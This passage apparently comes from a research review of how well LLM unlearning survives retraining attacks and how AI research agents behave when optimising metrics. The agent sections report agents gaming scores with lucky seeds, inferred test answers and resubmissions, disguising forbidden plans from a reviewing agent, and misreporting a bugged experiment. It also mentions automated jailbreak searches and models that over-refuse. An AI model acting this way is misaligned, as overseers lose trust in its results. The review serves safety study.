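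The best control is a model that never had the knowledge and receives the same retraining. Suppose retraining raises the control's accuracy from 25% to 35%, while the unlearned model reaches 60% and the original model scored 64%. The unlearned model has then regained at most 25 of a possible 29 points beyond what the retraining could have taught, so the recovery falls from 88% to 86%. If the control had reached 50%, the recovery would be only 10/14, or 71%, and the evidence for hidden knowledge would be much weaker.

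*UNO* (2025) applies this control to image generators, comparing each unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forgotten images. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer forgotten images after retraining than the model trained from scratch did, but on photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model produced more. Each result comes from a single run with 128 images, but the comparison shows why a fixed threshold for recovery would not work on both datasets.

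To get a large language model that never learned hazardous knowledge, researchers would have to train one from scratch on filtered data. A less expensive control is to retrain the unlearned model on text that cannot contain the answers. A small 2026 replication retrained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on primary-school maths problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy, the same share as in the test with ten biology examples on Zephyr-7B. The NPO version recovered 48%, and the lowest of the six recovered 14%.

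Training on maths problems can restore a damaged model's general abilities, even though it cannot teach the model virology. After this training, the model unlearned with gradient difference improved from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology and from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU, so its gain on hazardous questions may have been part of a general recovery. The RMU model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%, so a general improvement cannot explain its WMDP result.

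### Whether the model can use what it recovers

When Hu and colleagues retrained a version of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, the model regained its multiple-choice score but still could not write a sensible answer. The last row comes from a variant of their test that used knowledge of which layer RMU had altered.

| Stage | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
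| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After retraining | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After the variant | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary retraining restored 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost quality of written answers, most of which just repeated one token. The variant restored 73% of the lost written quality and 45% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy. The model therefore still had the knowledge needed for written answers after ordinary retraining, but the scrambling kept it from expressing that knowledge.

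How researchers score multiple-choice answers also affects relearning tests. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had been unlearned with RMU and NPO. Accuracy returned to about the original level when judged by the most probable letter, but it did not recover in the same way when judged by the answer texts, particularly for NPO. They also found that models tended to need fewer retraining examples when the examples had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A team that knows how a model was unlearned may therefore report an easier recovery than a team that doesn't.

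The 2026 replication examined whether RMU models' written explanations supported their answers to questions they had answered incorrectly after unlearning but correctly after a recovery test. The explanation supported the correct option in only 40% of these answers. It did not support that option in 23%, and it was contradictory or incoherent in 37%. For a variant of RMU, the share with supporting explanations was 47%.

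These percentages come from cancelling a direction in the activations, not from retraining. A smaller check after retraining showed a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which models they came from. The percentages should be compared with 60–63%, the share of explanations that were genuine on questions the same models had answered correctly throughout. Much of the incoherence was therefore damage from unlearning that the recovery test did not repair. The samples were also small.

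Incoherent explanations do not show that the knowledge is gone. A model that knows nothing about virology will not choose the right letter much more often than chance, however it is retrained on maths problems, so a multiple-choice score well above that of an ignorant model is good evidence that the weights still contain the information. Judging whether the model could help with an attack requires looking at its written answers. The recoveries in multiple-choice accuracy overstate that danger, at least until someone also repairs the model's writing.

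### When little comes back

Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for an adaptive version of it. Some other models regained little, but their behaviour on general text had already collapsed. A model this damaged will recover little when retrained, so researchers who looked only at recovery would count it as successfully unlearned.

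Deeb and Roger point out that their test can miss knowledge hidden in a model that still works. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also requires dividing what the model should forget into independent facts, which is hard to do for a skill such as writing computer code.

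## Do newer unlearning methods hold up under further training?

Newer methods resist further training for longer than RMU did, but some of the strongest reported results were weaker when other researchers repeated the tests. Filtering the unwanted knowledge out of the training data has been the most durable approach so far, but it requires training a new model. Other approaches include training models to resist retraining and training a fresh network to imitate an unlearned model.

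### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues built a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance), which they describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They begin by scrambling a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Then they rehearse the attack. In each of 750 steps, they retrain the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, see how the retrained version handles hazardous text, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. For biology, they minimise

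4 × L(attack(θ)) + R(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated retraining. L is lowest when the retrained model's predictions on hazardous text are as uncertain as possible. R penalises worse predictions and changed activations on ordinary text. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible, so they calculate the correction for the retrained weights and apply it to the original ones.

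Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 retraining attacks for biology and 24 for the other subjects, with 500 steps as the default. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent, and the figures after retraining are averaged over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before → after retraining | TAR, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
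| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

On biology, the RMU model regained 86% of its lost accuracy and the TAR model 17%. But TAR lowered accuracy on other MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average, compared with about 1 point for RMU. Averaging over attacks is also a generous way to score a defence, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted some kinds of retraining less well than others.

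### What happened when others repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the TAR paper's attacks on its biology model, using the original code and five random seeds per attack. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of retraining, while a later version claims only hundreds. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy only to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

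The published figures were within the range of the reruns, so nothing suggests that they were wrong, but each came from a single run and results varied widely between runs. If an attack succeeds in one run out of three, someone who tries it once will probably report that the defence held, while five tries will produce at least one success with a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Reporting the best of several runs makes a new method look better than it is, but it is the fair way to score an attack on a defence, because a real attacker can also try again.

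Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The original test code always presented the retraining examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. At two of the learning rates tested, the worst of five runs with shuffled examples left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. Replacing the original training code with a widely used equivalent also made recovery more consistent for both methods. For TAR, small changes to the settings had the same effect. The researchers' analysis suggests that TAR mostly disrupted particular kinds of retraining and did not remove the knowledge.

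Scores also depended on the test format. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or people read its written answers. TAR's developers independently released a second version after finding that biology text had contaminated the data meant to protect the model's other abilities. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" far more often than the first.

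The damage went well beyond biology. The table compares the original model with the second version of TAR, in per cent.

| Test | Original model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa's group had used MMLU to check what the model could still do after unlearning. Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse in its scores on other tests to nonsensical output, which barely affects a multiple-choice score. The last row shows that training a model to withhold knowledge about weapons also made it more willing to answer other harmful requests.

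Outside tests have continued to find less resistance than developers report. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, one of them TAR. For each model and attack, they searched for the most damaging settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by at most 10%. After the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1. This scale measures whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they have lost knowledge, so it is weak evidence about unlearning. They also cite a review finding that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred.

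### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

If unlearning changes a model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its weights, one remedy is to keep the behaviour and discard the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by using distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to give the same predictions as the unlearned model (the teacher).

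The researchers first tested whether making a model behave as if it had never learned something also makes that thing hard to relearn. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical predictions on both languages. The bilingual model would then have looked as if it had never seen Korean on any test of its answers. Yet when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

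Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They distilled this model into one with random weights, using unlabelled text. The student resisted retraining much better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data. Its resistance depended on how good the teacher was. In one version of the experiment, models had to forget multiplication and division. A teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted retraining less than the students of better teachers.

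Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old network, which makes the model more resistant but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining takes and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

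Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and at most 500 steps of retraining. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, where it again slowed relearning. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods reached a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. They suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair restores the advantage at this scale.

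Later work on distillation has tested resistance less severely. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to copy a version instructed to withhold certain facts. Its reported robustness test on Harry Potter questions uses a prompt telling the model to ignore its instructions, not further training. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) retrains its model, which handles images as well as text. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%, although more of the knowledge returned as the share of images grew.

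### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A model that never learned a fact cannot have hidden knowledge of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. Documents containing at least two words from a keyword list, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, went to a small classifier that judged whether they were really about hazardous biology. The researchers also tried removing every document the keyword list caught. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from an existing model, so using it there means training a replacement.

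O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this more than ten times better than the post-training defences they compared it with. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid those defences but did not raise the filtered models' scores. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

They also found a problem with WMDP itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model could score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. This makes the 45% that Qi and colleagues got from the early TAR model weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it appears, but the 62% that RMU models reached after retraining is well above what this shortcut gives. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models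 could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second test that scores each answer separately.

The shortcut may also explain why one experiment failed. The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting a filtered model to know even less biology, but its scores often rose. The false text could not have taught the model the right answers, so they suspect it helped the model exploit patterns in the questions.

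Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt contained a paper with the information. Adding a post-training defence reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a prompt with the answer. Filtering also seems to prevent models from learning precise knowledge but not tendencies such as producing toxic text. The models were weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could run many more. They expect the main obstacle for an attacker to be collecting good hazardous data.

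Filtering also depends on accurate labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) names labelling huge datasets accurately as the main difficulty. Its method instead steers unwanted knowledge into particular weights during pretraining, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words instead of whole documents, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted words.

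### How much retraining counts as resistance

Filtering looks far weaker in a different test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filter medical documents out of the pretraining text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then count how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows their largest models, which have about a billion weights. Losses are measured before retraining and are relative to the unfiltered model, and higher loss means worse answers.

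| Method | PubMed tokens needed (millions) | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering single words | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering plus suppression | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the retraining needed by about 20. RMU added little, even though it did more damage to medical answers at the start, so a worse starting point doesn't fully explain the advantage of suppression. The gap also grew with model size, although the researchers changed some settings for the largest model. But on medical questions, the suppressed model ended retraining about level with the model whose training data had single words removed.

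The 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone are not directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments used different tests to decide when resistance had ended. 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model much medicine. It may be enough to teach the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and that alone improves next-word prediction. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about particular facts. A claim that a method resists a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless the test is also given.

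Relearning resistance can also rise because a model is damaged, as with the unlearned models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Some researchers have tried to predict resistance from how far unlearning moves a model's weights, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that random or destructive changes also move them far. It proposes measuring whether the change falls on weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and spares the rest. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the method's objective, in experiments on image classifiers. It also reports performance on the remaining data, which guards against slowing relearning simply by damaging the model.

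Attacks need to be chosen as carefully as test questions. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but attacks that helped shape a defence are not a held-out test of it. The newest post-training results also need caution because they come from the developers' own tests, as TAR's did before Qi and colleagues reran them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that extending unlearning to directions along which the activations vary little lowers accuracy after retraining, on both biology and cybersecurity, without lowering MMLU scores.

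## What did AI research agents do when given a metric to improve?

The agents raised the metric, usually by a lot, but the gains were often smaller or harder to detect when researchers tested them in other settings. These agents are language models that propose, run and interpret experiments in a loop with little human input. In 2026, several teams gave them metrics to improve in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probes and ways of training safer models. The gains held up best when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once and could not see the final test.

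### Improving an SAE on data with known features

In March 2026, Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features that he had built with Garriga-Alonso. Training an SAE on it takes about 20 minutes, so an agent can test many ideas in a day. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin steered it lightly by editing a list of suggestions while it worked.

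The best earlier SAE scored 0.88 on F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, matching linear probes trained on the correct labels. The average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated that an SAE of this size, with 4,096 latents, could reach only about 0.87 even if its latents were always active at the right times, so Claude had closed about two thirds of the gap between the earlier SAE and that limit.

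Claude started from a Matryoshka SAE, with its nested groups of latents, and made five main changes.

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Start with more active latents and reduce the number steadily | makes the sparsity limit tighten during training |
| Block most training signals between the nested groups | stops the middle-sized groups from altering the latents in the smaller ones |
| Sort latents by how often they are active | keeps the most common latents in the smallest groups |
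| Give more weight to inputs with a large error | makes the SAE work harder on what it reconstructs badly |
| Refine the latents' activations in an extra step | corrects some of the encoder's first guesses |

Some of these were already options in Chanin's code or ideas he had suggested. Claude found the last two by reading papers. The extra step came from a 2010 paper that Chanin had not known about. After making a first reconstruction, the SAE passes the remaining error back through the encoder and adds 0.3 times the result to the latents' activations.

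Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activation is (1, 0), so only the first latent should be active. A simple encoder that measures overlap gives them activations of 1 and 0.6. The reconstruction is then (1.36, 0.48), with an error of (−0.36, −0.48). Passing this error through the encoder gives −0.36 and −0.6, and adding 0.3 times these values to the original activations gives 0.89 and 0.42. The second latent's activation has fallen from 60% to 47% of the first's, which makes it easier to leave out.

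When Chanin and Claude used more than three extra steps, or let the SAE learn the 0.3 or a separate encoder for each step, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features worse. An agent working on a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, would see only the rise in variance explained and would probably keep these versions.

Claude also misread some of its own results. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Chanin also had to push it towards new ideas, because it tended to keep building on whatever had worked first.

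Chanin could not establish whether the improvements carry over to language models. In those models, the extra step seemed to break SAEs at the 0.3 setting, and at lower settings he could not distinguish any gain from the noise in SAEBench's scores. Testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. The related step-by-step design by Vafaii and colleagues later beat other SAEs on two real-model tests. But Claude had tuned its own version on a single artificial dataset, and Chanin suspects that some of the gain is specific to that dataset. Another researcher gave Claude agents the same task and reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different change, but did not test it on a language model.

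### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers could see the target on Chanin's artificial data, which is rare in alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues of a problem that researchers can also score automatically. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a small-scale version of this, the study used a weak language model as the teacher and a stronger one as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. The student could learn only from the teacher's imperfect labels, and the agents had to find a way for the student to do better than the teacher.

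The metric was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right, a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, and a new method brings the student to 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and shared results and code with the others. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored much lower, though still almost three times the researchers' score.

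The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to maths and coding tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. According to a summary of the study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding, where it relied on the student's poor first guesses.

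A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the top method. It also tested only one idea, and the researchers suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences partly explains the small gain.

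### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

The agents also found ways to raise the score without the student learning anything useful from the teacher. Some relied on patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being the right one. In the coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, some agents ran the programs instead. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or used the returned scores to work out some of the test answers.

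Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand, but none of the researchers predicted these shortcuts. When they closed some of the shortcuts, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on shortcuts.

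Part of the test data resembled the training data, and the rest was out-of-distribution, meaning that it came from a different source or was harder. A trick that depends on a quirk of the training data should fail on out-of-distribution data, but the tricks for maths and coding worked there too, probably because the new problems had the same quirks. For example, the most common answer to a harder maths problem can still be the right one.

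The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, and their scores covered both parts of the test, so picking lucky seeds raised the out-of-distribution score too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The 0.94 on maths is better evidence for the best method, because the agents had developed it on chat data. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards.

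### Agents that could not see the final test

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had stronger protections. It gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one of ten problems to fix in a small open model, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with jailbreaks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

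For each problem, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, while 0.8, 0.5 and 0 give 0. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

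The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. Before each training run, another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Agents had to describe each method in writing before they knew its result. Methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or instruction following did not count. The final checks were a benchmark the agents never saw and Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents difficult conversations to test another, and a judge rates the tested model's behaviour.

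According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were improving. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that the researchers chose for further tests beat the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose these methods, so Petri was the more independent test.

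The agents outscored 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems the humans proposed methods for. But the humans had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

#### What happened with only one benchmark

Another experiment shows how much the choice of metric mattered. The researchers gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or other data. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not seen, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, leaving the model worse on the first and almost unchanged on the second.

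They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Each team's winning method had an average change within 0.03 of zero on three tests the team had not worked on.

A model can resist jailbreaks simply by refusing more requests. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests scored higher than the accepted ones, closing 80.1% of the gap compared with 28.6% on one benchmark, and 95.2% compared with 43.1% on the other. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the separate check for these refusals, the agents would have had an incentive to produce models like that.

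#### How much the last part of the climb was worth

For two problems, Chen and colleagues also audited methods ranked at different positions on the agents' leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
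| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top method did no better in the audits than the middle one, although its benchmark score was higher. With only four methods for each problem, the researchers could not tell whether the gains had stopped or were continuing too slowly to detect.

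Their check on general abilities was also less strict than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary says the agents improved the benchmarks without degrading capabilities, but the instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say it rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

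After the runs, a monitor looked for cheating in the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing agent. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

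In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours the agent closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was improving the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test of the result.

### A search that partly followed noise

A metric can mislead an automated search even if the system isn't trying to cheat. Kramár and colleagues designed some of their probes for Gemini with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, scoring each by its errors on validation data. The best score improved sharply early in the search, which the researchers attribute to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit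 the particular mix of errors they were measuring. To reduce the noise, they had the system train each design with several seeds.

On separate test data, AlphaEvolve's gain was real but smaller than the search had suggested. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for an attention probe, the kind of design the search had started from. The design the researchers chose from their own had an error of 2.64%, which was not significantly different from AlphaEvolve's. Another of their designs had an error of 2.50%, but they passed it over because its error bars were much wider. AlphaEvolve's solution was similar to theirs in that it used the highest score in a text instead of the average.

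The search score did not include jailbreaks, and the final design's results on them were mixed. On a set of known jailbreaks, the attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks, a design from early in the search missed 42.3%, and the final design missed 11.3%. On a different set, in which a language model had hidden the attacks inside stories, the final design missed 27.6% and the attention probe missed 43.4%. These figures have no error bars, but the first set shows how a search can lower a probe's overall error and still make it worse at something the score does not cover.

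The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In early runs, it sometimes made the prompts so long that the servers crashed, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting missing responses as failures. They recommend starting with short searches, watching measures the system is not trying to improve, and repairing the scoring before running a longer search.

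### When agents had to judge the evidence themselves

In these studies, a program told the agents how well each attempt had done. But *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) withheld the final score until the agents had finished, so they had to decide for themselves what their experiments showed. Ten agents each received 20 concepts, such as "Portuguese", and had to submit the best latent for each from the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw how strongly each latent responded.

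Tan and colleagues compared the agents' choices with reference latents that experts had selected. The rank score measures how prominent a latent is among those active on relevant text. Selectivity measures whether the latent separates relevant text from similar but irrelevant text, and steering measures whether amplifying it makes the model produce the concept. The table gives the best agent's result on each score, so the figures come from different agents.

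| Score | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 75.35 | 100.00 |
| Selectivity | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity, which they could estimate with their own sentences, but were far behind on steering, which their tools did not let them test. This matches the earlier finding that a latent can detect a concept well without being effective for steering the model towards it.

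Some agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 tested a Portuguese sentence and its English translation, but submitted a latent that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and its report dismissed the response as negligible. But Claude Opus 5 avoided this kind of error when it was looking for a latent for cats. It found one that was active on sentences about cats but also on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", concluded that the latent was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

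More searching did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most requests to the SAE but came sixth overall, while the winner, Kimi K3, made among the fewest.

The benchmark's own scores are proxies too. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent with perfect selectivity that steered the model slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 compared with 85.0). Its overall score was 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the experts, because the latent was weakly active and so had a rank score of 3.97. The steering score also does not penalise broken text. For the concept "real estate", Kimi K3 chose a latent that steered more strongly than a more selective alternative, but the share of garbled answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

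## Would AI agents repeat these errors at a larger scale?

AI agents would probably repeat these errors wherever the metric is flawed, because an agent that tries a thousand variants is more likely to find one that exploits the flaw than a person who tries ten. Errors from noise are less worrying, since repeated runs expose them and agents can easily do many runs. Researchers have observed both effects in small studies. Nobody has yet seen what happens when agents do most of the research in a field, so claims about that are forecasts.

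*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed version of this worry. It considers automated alignment research, in which AI agents would do much of the work of making later AI systems safe. It argues that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, their research could contain serious errors that nobody notices. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, they may produce more than humans can review, and later work may build on unchecked results. Others add that the checks needed to expose an error may not exist yet.

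### What more tries do to a score

When equally good variants are each scored once with normally distributed noise, the best score beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations among 10 variants, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Chanin measured noise with a standard deviation of 0.021 in targeted probe perturbation, so testing 100 variants that improve nothing and keeping the best would produce an apparent gain of about 0.05, more than half the score of the SAE he tested.

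The last column of the table covers a different problem and assumes, for illustration, that one variant in 200 exploits a flaw in the metric.

| Variants tried | Apparent gain, one run each | Apparent gain, five runs each | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.030 | 99% |

The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, and averaging five runs cuts it by more than half. But more seeds don't fix a flawed metric. An SAE that absorbs features looks sparser on every seed, so repeating the test only makes the researcher more confident in a misleading score.

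*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the term "overfitting tax" to describe how a search that ranks more attempts is more likely to pick one whose score overstates its quality. Its examples include lucky seeds and shortcuts in the data, which need different remedies. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in AI research agents, describes agents gaming their self-reported metrics. It also attributes overfitting to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the winner.

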